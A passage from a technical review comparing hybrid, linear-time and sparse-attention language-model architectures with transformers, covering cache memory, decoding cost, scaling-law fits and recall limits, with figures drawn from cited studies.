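| Type of layer | 32,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 sets of keys and values | 512 MiB | 16,384 MiB |
| Full attention, 8 shared sets | 128 MiB | 4,096 MiB |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens, 8 shared sets | 16 MiB | 16 MiB |
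| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB | 1.05 MiB |

The saving depends heavily on the baseline. Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3, a transformer in which three quarters of the layers already used sliding windows, and replaced those layers. This cut the layers' memory 15-fold, whereas replacing full-attention layers that share keys would have cut it 121-fold. Computation in the sliding-window layers already grew in proportion to length, so replacing them made little difference to how the model's computation scales.

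Attention layers can also store less per token. Kimi K3's attention layers keep one short compressed vector for each token and can recover every head's keys and values from it. SGLang's developers estimate that this takes 1.125 kilobytes per token in each layer, more than 40 times less than the 48 kilobytes needed without compression. If all 93 layers used this compressed attention, a million tokens would need about 105 gigabytes on each chip of an eight-chip server. Because 69 of the layers are linear-time, K3 needs about 27 gigabytes plus a fixed 54 megabytes. The hybrid layout therefore cuts memory about fourfold, much less than the compression does, and a pure transformer could use the same compression.

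### Why a smaller cache makes output cheaper

Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process many tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits its speed. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, the chips have to fetch the weights they use and the conversation's cache from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations.

Providers spread this cost by serving many conversations in a batch. The chips fetch the weights once per step and use them for every conversation, but each conversation has its own cache. Memory traffic per output token is then

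size of the weights / number of conversations + size of one cache

Suppose the example model runs on a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 860 after the weights. With full attention, the server can hold two conversations of a million tokens each and moves 140/2 + 328 = 398 gigabytes per token produced. The hybrid fits ten conversations and moves 140/10 + 82 = 96 gigabytes, about a quarter as much. With only one conversation on the server, full attention would move just 2.1 times as much data as the hybrid, because both would have to fetch the same 140 gigabytes of weights. A purely linear-time model could serve a thousand such conversations and move less than half a gigabyte per token, including writing each state back, so arithmetic would probably limit its speed.

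Batching also extends the benefit to shorter texts. In a batch of 64, each conversation's share of the weights is 2.2 gigabytes, and a full-attention cache reaches that size at about 6,700 tokens, an eighth of the crossover length for arithmetic. Replacing attention can therefore make decoding cheaper at lengths where it barely reduces the number of operations.

### Measured speeds

Zhang and colleagues compared Kimi Linear with a full-attention model that had the same number of layers and heads and used the compressed cache. In prefill, the two ran at about the same speed from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but Kimi Linear was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Kimi Linear has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, which limits its savings in attention to fourfold.

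Zhang and colleagues report a decoding time of 1.84 milliseconds per output token at a million tokens, compared with 11.48, which they give as a 6.3-fold speed-up. They attribute this to the larger batches that a smaller cache allows. In the simple calculation above, a cache a quarter of the size should give only about a fourfold speed-up. Rounding may explain some of the difference, because memory with room for 1.9 large caches can serve only one conversation but can hold seven caches a quarter of the size. Differences in software may also contribute. The gain is real, but it was measured at one extreme length, and it would be a mistake to apply it to all use of the model.

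*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* reports results for SambaY at a more ordinary length, with prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 32,000. The 3.8-billion-parameter version produced up to ten times as many tokens per second as a comparable transformer. Small models have fewer weights, so the cache makes up more of their memory traffic, and SambaY stores only one full cache for the whole network.

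Hybrid models can still run out of memory. SemiAnalysis replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on Kimi K3, a hybrid, with a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per turn. After loading the weights, a server of Nvidia B300 chips had room to cache 3.25 million tokens. Running more than eight sessions at once did not increase total output, because the server had to delete caches it would soon need again. The server could in theory have reused stored work for 95% of the input, but the share it actually reused fell below 10%.

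Stored work is also harder to reuse with a fixed-size state. An attention cache for a shared opening, such as a long set of instructions, can be reused for any later request that begins the same way. A linear-time layer overwrites its state at every token, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another program for running models, describes saving copies at the end of each prompt and at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. One layer's state takes as much space as the compressed cache for a few thousand tokens, so saving a copy at every token would use far more memory than attention does.

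These copies make stored memory grow with sequence length, even for a purely linear-time model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, saving a copy every 32,000 tokens takes about 5 gigabytes over a million tokens, still some 60 times less than the transformer's 328 gigabytes.

### What sparse attention costs

Linear-time models also have to compete with sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek's use of it in a leading model. An indexer picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, so once the context exceeds that length, the main attention step takes the same amount of computation per query. But the indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so total computation remains quadratic.

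However, each of the indexer's comparisons takes about an eighth as much work as one in the main step. The indexer's heads have half the total width of the main ones, it computes scores without adding up any values, and it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Each of these differences roughly halves the work.

DeepSeek measured costs on its own service, using Nvidia H800 chips priced at $2 per hour. Its curves show that the cost of a prompt token rises about 8 times more slowly with position than in its previous model, which used full attention, and the cost of an output token rises about 20 times more slowly. At position 128,000, a prompt token costs about 3.5 times less than in the previous model, and an output token about 9 times less. The company found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. It made the new model by training an existing one further, which avoided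 risking a full pretraining run on the new design.

This version left the cache at full size. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens before storing them. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. DeepSeek estimates that the cache is about 2% as large as in a standard design with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each, the arrangement in the 70-billion-parameter example. At that ratio, the example's cache would shrink from 328 gigabytes to less than 7, compared with 82 for the hybrid.

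DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, goes further by letting layers share cache entries and storing them at 4-bit precision. Its cache for distant tokens takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. The company's first model needed 437 times as much memory per token. The computation per decoded token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens, in a count that gives low-precision operations less weight.

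### Is it only a constant factor?

Sceptics argue that no design has yet avoided quadratic computation without losing quality. Kimi Linear keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, and DeepSeek's indexer still scores every token. Mamba and its relatives are linear when used alone, but they have lagged behind transformers at the size of leading models. On this view, the successful designs only reduce attention's computation by a constant factor, so forecasts should treat them like any other efficiency improvement.

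The description is largely correct, though SambaY is a partial exception. While the model reads a prompt, its one full attention layer only has to store keys and values, so prefill time grows linearly with prompt length. The model must still read the growing cache for each token it generates, so the time to generate long outputs remains quadratic in their length.

Whether this makes the designs unimportant depends on the length of the text. In the example model, attention averaged over a whole text uses as much computation as the weights at about 107,000 tokens. Dividing attention's computation by k multiplies that length by k, to about 430,000 tokens for a factor of four and 850,000 for a factor of eight. Up to those lengths, a purely linear-time model could at most halve the remaining computation.

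If attention needed an eighth of the computation, a transformer would use on average 1.12 times as much computation per token as its weights alone require for a text of 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much for a million, and 12.7 times as much for ten million. A linear-time model could only bring this ratio down to 1. At 100,000 tokens, the improved transformer is therefore practically as good as a linear-time model. At a million, it captures most of the saving, since the ratio falls from 10.4 to 2.2. Linear scaling matters more at ten million, where the improved transformer would need almost 13 times as much computation as the linear-time model.

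The objection is therefore strongest against purely linear-time designs, since constant-factor savings already provide most of the benefit expected from them at the context lengths people now use. It is weaker against hybrids and sparse attention. A user who pays a quarter as much for a long session benefits equally whether the saving comes from a constant factor or from better scaling. The difference matters to a forecaster because growth in context length eventually cancels a constant-factor saving. If contexts double in length every year, an eightfold saving per token offsets three years of growth, while a linear-time model's computation per token would not rise.

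Developers can also keep finding new constant-factor savings. V4's smaller model, V4-Flash, needs 7% of V3.2's cache at a million tokens, and V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so the cache shrank more than 50-fold between December 2025 and September 2026. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, but switching from attention to a 3-to-1 hybrid could not save as much by itself. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

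If V4.1-Flash's decoding cost keeps rising in a straight line beyond the range DeepSeek plotted, it will be double its short-text level at about 4 million tokens and about 26 times that level at 100 million. A purely linear-time model would cost much less to run at 100 million tokens, provided that its fixed-size state still held what the task required.

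## Do these models improve with scale as fast as transformers?

Saving computation on long texts helps little if the model also learns less from its training, as LSTMs did. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a text about as well as transformers but did worse on later ones, and that transformers pulled ahead as models grew. The first claims that newer designs matched transformers were based on small models. In 2023 Gu and Dao reported that Mamba matched a modern transformer recipe at sizes from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli and colleagues used small artificial tasks to pick promising designs, a method they called MAD. They then trained more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and their best hybrids reached a lower loss than transformers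 for the same compute.

Later experiments support that result for hybrids, at least up to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the estimate, a transformer needs anywhere from about the same amount of training as a hybrid to nearly twice as much to reach the same loss. No experiment has established that hybrids' scaling exponents differ from a transformer's. The evidence on purely linear models is more mixed.

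### Olmo Hybrid's scaling fits

Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a purely linear model built from Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention, all under matched conditions. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 training tokens per parameter. (Hoffmann and colleagues had found that about 20 makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.) Merrill's team lowered the learning rate to zero before each measurement, as developers do at the end of training, so that one long run could replace five separate ones. This gave 35 measurements per architecture, each averaged over 11 collections of text held out from training.

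They then fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to each architecture. When all five constants could vary, the fits gave the following exponents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Architecture | α (parameters) | β (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) |
| Hybrid | 0.23 (0.15–0.27) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) |
| Purely linear | 0.18 (0.14–0.26) | 0.23 (0.19–0.26) |

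The intervals overlap so much that the exponents are statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't show that they are equal. A difference of 0.01 in β would fit easily within these intervals, and over ten trillion tokens it could reduce the training needed by more than any other measured difference.

To compare the architectures more precisely, Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for all of them and fitted only E, A and B. The data constant B was 94.9 for the transformer (interval 88.7 to 102.0) and 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1), and the intervals do not overlap. The hybrid's A was also slightly lower, but by less than the uncertainty.

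If the two architectures differed only in B, the hybrid would reach any given loss with

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times fewer tokens. This is close to the savings that Merrill and colleagues project from the fit with free exponents: 1.3-fold for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.7-fold at 7 billion and 1.9-fold at 70 billion.

The architectures differ in more than B, which makes this agreement less reassuring. With the exponents fixed, the hybrid also has a slightly higher irreducible loss, E, of 1.58 against 1.55. When all the fitted constants are used, the saving for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens drops to about 1.4-fold, and it disappears after a few trillion tokens. The intervals for E overlap, so the hybrid's higher value may be an accident of the fit, but the factor of 1.8 still depends heavily on E, which cannot be estimated precisely from small models.

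The projected saving at 70 billion parameters is also calculated at a loss of 2.474, the lowest that any of the small models reached. A transformer of that size would get to that loss after only 9 billion tokens and the hybrid after 4.8 billion, but developers train models that large on trillions. The factor of 1.9 therefore describes only the very start of a real training run. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.8, where 1 means no saving. Of the six model sizes in the projection, only the 3-billion-parameter one has an interval that excludes 1.

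Merrill and colleagues also projected the loss each architecture would reach if developers divided a compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | Hybrid | Purely linear | Hybrid minus transformer, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | 3.53 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 2.76 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 2.49 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
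| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.10 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.04 lower than the transformer's, or about 4% lower perplexity. The transformer would need roughly 1.7 times as much compute to catch up, based on its fitted curve. But the uncertainty interval for the difference in loss includes zero at this budget and at every larger one. The largest runs in the fit used about 10^21 FLOP, so the hybrid's advantage is statistically clear only within the range the team tested.

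### The 7-billion-parameter run

Merrill and colleagues then trained a full-sized model, Olmo Hybrid 7B, on about 6 trillion tokens and compared it with the transformer Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid matched the transformer's final loss on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. The transformer therefore needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss and about 2 times as many to reach the same MMLU score. On six other benchmarks, the hybrid needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters and trained at nearly the same speed, so training on fewer tokens took proportionally less compute.

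The hybrid's results at the end of pretraining were mixed. It scored 17.1 on code, against the transformer's 19.6, and 66.8 against 68.5 on general question answering. It was also behind on two held-out benchmarks, a set of programming problems (2.9 against 6.3) and DeepMind's mathematics questions (13.2 against 15.7). It was ahead by about four points on the main mathematics tests and on multiple-choice questions. After mid-training, a further phase of training on selected data, the hybrid was ahead in all five main categories and level with the transformer on the two held-out benchmarks.

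This comparison is the best evidence that the advantage persists beyond small models, but it was less controlled than the scaling fits. The hybrid used an improved data mix, which the Allen Institute had prepared for a larger Olmo 3 model, and a different learning rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues saw similar early trends in a preliminary run with the older data, so the data mix probably does not explain the whole gain. Three quarters of the transformer's layers also used sliding windows instead of full attention. The experiment therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet layers are better than sliding windows in those positions, but it did not test a transformer with full attention in every layer.

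The large models also provide a check on the formula, which predicted the final loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 transformer, it predicted a loss of 2.05, and the actual loss was 2.02. That 0.03 error equals the difference between the hybrid and the transformer at 7 billion parameters (2.14 against 2.17), so the formula is too imprecise to predict which would have the lower loss at 32 billion.

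### What other teams found for hybrids

Other teams have mostly found smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Kimi Linear, a hybrid, has a compute multiplier of about 1.16 over a full-attention transformer when compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens for each. This means the hybrid needs about 14% less compute to reach the same loss.

*Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ring-linear, two hybrids from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group. The larger has 104 billion parameters and uses 6.1 billion of them per token, not counting embeddings (the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers). The team fitted curves of loss against training compute for several ratios of linear to full attention. The hybrids had a lower loss than the transformer throughout. The team chose a ratio of seven to one, which worked well at high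 compute budgets, for the larger model and four to one for the smaller.

Bae and colleagues at Meta compared models of about 1 billion parameters after the same number of training tokens and after the same amount of compute. The other designs need less compute per token than a transformer, so they can train on more text with the same total compute.

| Model | Loss after 60 billion tokens | Loss at equal compute |
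|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.758 | 2.736 |
| Sliding windows with three full-attention layers | 2.741 | 2.724 |
| Hybrid with separate layers | 2.735 | 2.716 |
| Hybrid with parallel heads | 2.728 | 2.709 |

At equal compute, the hybrid with separate layers had a loss 0.034 lower than the transformer's. A little over half of that advantage came from the additional 13 billion tokens it could train on.

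Bae and colleagues repeated the comparison at four sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, and five compute budgets, from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP. At each budget, the best hybrid with separate layers had a loss 0.06 to 0.12 lower than the best transformer's. The gap did not grow steadily with compute, so these results don't show that the hybrid has a clearly better exponent. The largest transformer's results are also irregular. When its budget doubled from 4 × 10^19 to 8 × 10^19, its loss fell only from 3.28 to 3.21, while the equivalent hybrid's fell from 3.15 to 2.96. A poorly tuned transformer run may therefore have widened the gap at that size.

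Qiao, Xu and colleagues fitted scaling laws to a transformer and six hybrids in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (June 2026), and found nearly identical curves for ordinary loss. Each hybrid alternated one efficient layer with one full-attention layer. Three of the hybrids used sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. The others used Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention with a fixed decay factor. The models had between 15 million and 480 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

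They also fitted LongPPL, a version of perplexity designed to reflect how well a model uses distant parts of a text. The architectures' scores differed widely early in training, and the hybrid with 2,048-token windows was clearly the worst. The differences shrank with more training, and all the hybrids ended up close to the transformer.

Qiao and colleagues explain the convergence by showing which layers carry information from distant text. They limited some layers of trained hybrids to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the efficient layers barely changed LongPPL, even for Gated DeltaNet, whose state can in principle hold information from the whole text. Limiting the full-attention layers made it much worse. All six hybrids used the same kind of full attention, so they reached similar results once those layers had learned to use distant text. Wide windows delayed this learning, because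 a model that can predict most tokens from the last 2,048 improves little by using earlier ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of linear-time layer. Merrill and colleagues tested Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, each alone and in three-to-one hybrids. The table gives average bits per byte on reference answers in mathematics, code and question answering. Lower values mean the model predicts the answers better.

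| Model | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

Gated DeltaNet did better than Mamba-2 at every size. The Mamba-2 hybrid led the transformer up to 760 million parameters but fell behind at 1 billion, so an experiment that stopped at 760 million would have shown the hybrid ahead. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 7% at the smallest size to 2% at the largest. Models in the same column differ somewhat in their actual parameter counts, and the Mamba-2 hybrid's narrow loss at 1 billion is a single result that doesn't establish a trend. Still, this measure shows no sign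 of an advantage that grows with scale.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that Gated DeltaNet hybrids learn more from each token because they can represent kinds of computation that transformers cannot. One of their tests fits this explanation poorly. They modified Gated DeltaNet to widen the range of problems it can solve, but hybrids with the modification scored almost the same as hybrids without it (0.669 against 0.667 at 1 billion parameters).

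Details within a layer can matter as much as the choice of architecture. In Ring-linear, each attention head has its own fixed decay factor. Han and colleagues found that spacing these factors by a power law instead of evenly lowered the training loss by about 0.04, slightly more than the hybrid's advantage over the transformer in Meta's equal-compute comparison. A team that tunes its new design more carefully than its baseline could easily produce a difference of this size by accident.

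The ratio of layers explains much less. At 1 billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues found that a ratio of three to one scored 0.669, slightly better than one to one (0.674) or seven to one (0.675), where lower is better. In Meta's models, one to one gave the lowest loss after equal training data. But at equal compute, the loss of Meta's 350-million-parameter hybrids ranged only from 2.840 to 2.844, whether they had six attention layers or one.

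The choice of baseline has a larger effect. In Meta's comparison, a model that combined sliding windows with three layers of full attention achieved about three quarters of the hybrid's gain at equal compute (0.026 out of 0.034) without recurrent state. A hybrid will therefore look better against a transformer with full attention in every layer than against one that already uses sliding windows. Olmo Hybrid's result is more impressive because its baseline already uses them.

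How much of the benefit comes simply from needing less computation depends on context length and model size. Bae and colleagues calculate that a 1-billion-parameter transformer needs about 18% more computation than a Mamba model on texts of 8,000 tokens. In the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter transformer described earlier, attention added only about 7% at that length. An advantage measured in small models at equal compute will therefore shrink in larger ones unless training texts also get longer. When Bae and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter models on longer texts, the hybrid's lead over the transformer grew from 0.036 at 16,000 tokens to 0.085 at 32,000.

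The amount of training data may explain why Qiao and colleagues found no difference. They trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 160 in the Olmo experiments. The term B/D^β shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows, so a lower B matters less. With the constants that Merrill and colleagues fitted at fixed exponents, the hybrid's lower B reduces the loss of a 480-million-parameter model by 0.08 at 10 tokens per parameter, but by only 0.03 at 1,000. Half the layers in Qiao and colleagues' hybrids also used full attention, which limited how much the efficient layers could help or hurt.

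Because of these differences, no single multiplier applies to all hybrids. A saving of 10 to 50% in training compute fits most of the evidence for well-tuned hybrids on ordinary text lengths. The twofold savings come from particular benchmarks or from extrapolation.

### Purely linear models

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for purely linear models. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM. It stores its memory in a matrix, much as linear attention does, and can process training text in parallel. The paper draws on 672 training runs of xLSTM and of a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same training compute, over a compute range of almost five orders of magnitude.

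Beck and colleagues also tested whether xLSTM keeps improving when a small model is trained on far more text than is optimal for its training compute, which developers often do because a smaller model costs less to run. They trained models at seven ratios, from 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter, and fitted a power law of loss against compute at each. The exponent stayed about the same across the ratios, as it does for transformers.

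The results suggest that xLSTM's advantage comes mainly from needing less compute per token. For a given amount of training compute, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer and trained on a similar number of tokens. On a plot of loss against size, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line. A compute-optimal xLSTM therefore predicts about as well as a compute-optimal transformer of the same size, but takes less compute to train. Most of the runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, so this advantage, too, would shrink in larger models trained at that length.

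Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from xLSTM 7B's. A recipe tuned for the transformer might have narrowed the gap. The transformer baseline also used full attention in every layer, so the comparison favours xLSTM.

Other results are less favourable. Bae and colleagues found that Mamba-2 beat the transformer at equal compute but did slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data, so its lead, too, came from using less compute per token. In the Olmo fits, the purely linear Gated DeltaNet would need about 20% more tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters, while at 70 billion the transformer would need 1.7 times as many, but the intervals around both figures are wide enough that there may be no difference. Han and colleagues say that purely linear models often underperform in industrial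 use, particularly with larger models and longer texts.

Results from released models are consistent with that judgement, though they are a poor test of architecture. Merrill and colleagues evaluated Falcon Mamba, a purely linear model close to Olmo Hybrid in size and amount of training, with about 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. Falcon Mamba scored 34 on mathematics and 15 on code, while Olmo Hybrid scored 55 and 32. The gap was much smaller on multiple-choice science questions, where Falcon Mamba scored 64 and Olmo Hybrid scored 70. Falcon Mamba dates from 2024 and was trained on different data, so better training data could explain much of Olmo Hybrid's lead in mathematics and code.

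Neither the controlled experiments nor these released models go beyond about 7 billion parameters. Up to that size, purely linear models can match transformers in loss and can beat them when compared on computation.

### What equal loss can hide

A scaling law fitted to average loss can hide a model's weakness at recalling exact details from much earlier in a text, because the model can predict most tokens from the words just before them. Suppose that one token in a hundred requires such a detail, and that a linear-time model's loss on those tokens is 2 points higher than a transformer's. This adds 0.02 to its average loss. If its loss on the other 99 tokens is 0.02 lower than the transformer's, the two models will have almost the same average loss.

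In Meta's experiments, the Mamba-2 model had a lower loss than the transformer after pretraining with equal compute. Bae and colleagues then trained both models further on specific tasks. On summarising long government reports, Mamba-2 scored 13.1 and the transformer 20.6. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, Mamba-2 scored 36.5 and the transformer 51.9, though Mamba-2 was slightly ahead on SQuAD, another such test. The hybrid with separate layers stayed within about one point of the transformer on all three tasks.

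A hybrid's lower loss may not carry over to every skill either. Merrill and colleagues gave Olmo Hybrid much the same additional training that turned Olmo 3 into an assistant. After training to reason step by step, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU, compared with 74.9 for the transformer. But it scored lower on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with 66.2 to the transformer's 69.6. In the final version, trained to answer without long reasoning, the hybrid scored 10.1 on AIME and the transformer 23.5. The team suspects that the training data, developed for the transformer, suited the hybrid less well. The results also depended on settings in the software that ran the model, because small rounding errors can build up in a recurrent state. Better data and software may remove the deficit, but a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have put the hybrid ahead on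 the AIME problems.

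## What do they lose in recall and in-context learning?

Purely linear-time models fall furthest behind transformers in recall, the exact retrieval of something from earlier in the text. At in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, they match transformers on some tasks and fall behind on others. Adding a few layers of full attention restores most of the lost ability, and training the models differently restores part of it.

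### How much can a fixed-size state hold?

A state of b bits can take 2^b values. If there are more possible texts than values, at least two texts leave the model in the same state, so the model cannot tell them apart afterwards. A state of b bits therefore cannot preserve more than b bits of context.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that the size of a model's state limits how well it can copy. A string of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size D carries L·log₂D bits. If the state is k bits too small for the string, the model copies it correctly with a probability below 1 in 2^k. For a state ten bits too small, that is below 0.1%. The result holds for any update rule and any number of parameters.

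Real states are large, though. One linear-time layer of Olmo Hybrid 7B has 30 heads, each with a table of 96 × 192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the layer's state has

30 × 96 × 192 × 16 ≈ 8.8 million bits

A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so this one layer could in principle hold about 530,000 of them. Real text is more predictable, so more of it would fit. This capacity limit rules out perfect recall over unlimited text, but it cannot explain failures at a few thousand tokens.

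The layer reads its state by multiplying it with a query, which sets a tighter limit. The keys in this layer have 96 entries, so among any 97 keys, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, and multiplication preserves weighted sums. For example, if key 97 is half of key 1 plus half of key 2, the state has to return half of value 1 plus half of value 2 for key 97, whatever value came with that key in the text. A head can therefore return at most 96 arbitrary values exactly, and the 30 heads together at most 2,880.

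However, a language model only needs to score the right token above every other, not recover its value exactly. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much this helps. They used multi-query associative recall, a test in which the model reads a list of random key-value pairs and then must give the values for many of the keys. Their layer had 8 heads with 128-entry keys, so it could return at most 1,024 values exactly. After training on the test, a DeltaNet layer that had read 4,096 pairs gave the right token for 3,442 of them, and a plain linear attention layer did so for 3,018.

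The number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair per 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and one per 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. The number of parameters and the arrangement of the heads made little difference. With the smaller vocabulary, each value was one of 4,096 tokens and so carried 12 bits, or less than 0.4 bits per stored number. This is about 2% of what 16-bit numbers could hold. At one pair per 36 numbers, the Olmo Hybrid layer could recall about 15,000 pairs.

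Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derived a similar relation for Mamba. Interference from other pairs adds noise to every token's score, and the right token must score higher than every wrong one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the highest random score is roughly √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the average, so a larger vocabulary makes recall slightly harder. In their model, as in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, accuracy declines gradually as the state fills up.

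### Recall in ordinary text

Evidence that recall matters for ordinary language modelling dates back to *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which trained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters to compare attention with the linear-time and near-linear designs of the day. Tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and the other designs. For example, if "Omar Haddad" appears in a story and "Omar" appears again later, a "Haddad" that follows is such a token.

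At about 360 million parameters, the transformer's perplexity on the recall tokens was 1.98, against 3.82 for RWKV, a recurrent design. On all other tokens RWKV was slightly better, at 10.51 against 10.62. Making models larger did little to close the gap on recall tokens. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model using Hyena, a design based on long filters. Most of these older designs mixed tokens in a way that did not depend on the text, and the comparison did not include Mamba or DeltaNet.

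*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), by many of the same researchers, examined how recall depends on memory. Their model, Based, combined linear attention with a sliding window. Widening the window or lengthening the transformed keys enlarged the state, which improved recall but used up the memory that linear attention had saved. At the largest settings, the model's recall matched that of full attention.

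Newer update rules have narrowed the gap without closing it. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters with four of these rules (DeltaNet, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention) and compared them with softmax attention on 16 million tokens of educational web text. Recall tokens made up 1.7% of the text by the *Zoology* definition. The linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention's on recall tokens, and between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher on the rest.

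Kimi Delta Attention did best. Its loss was 0.12 higher than the transformer's on recall tokens but 0.02 lower on the others, so its average loss was about 0.02 lower.

The linear models' disadvantage depends on how far back the earlier mention is and how closely its context matches the current one. When a rare word reappeared at least 512 tokens after its first mention and followed the same word as before, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than softmax attention's, so softmax attention gave the right token about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability. When the preceding word was different, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.20. Attention is particularly good at finding an earlier passage that matches the current one and predicting the same continuation.

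### Copying and phone books

In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues tested this skill directly by training transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to repeat strings of up to 300 random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on test strings only slightly longer than that, while the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

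"Repeat After Me" also tested models pretrained on ordinary text. The prompt contained a made-up phone book, and the model had to give one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models predicted text slightly better than transformers of the same size.

Later that year Nvidia repeated the comparison with larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models, and a hybrid on the same data, each with about 8 billion parameters. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, along with layers that process each token separately.

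The transformer answered phone-book questions almost perfectly up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. The pure models, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, began to make mistakes when the phone book reached about 500 tokens. Training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens raised this length only to about 1,000. Mamba-2's wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the state had kept an approximate version of the number. The hybrid answered perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, and a version with further training on long texts did so beyond 150,000.

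Waleffe and colleagues also ran RULER, a set of synthetic tests of how well a model finds, tracks and combines information in long texts. The table gives percent accuracy on texts of about 4,000 tokens, after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a single hidden item | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Find one item among similar ones, easiest version | 99.5 | 40.3 | 89.5 |
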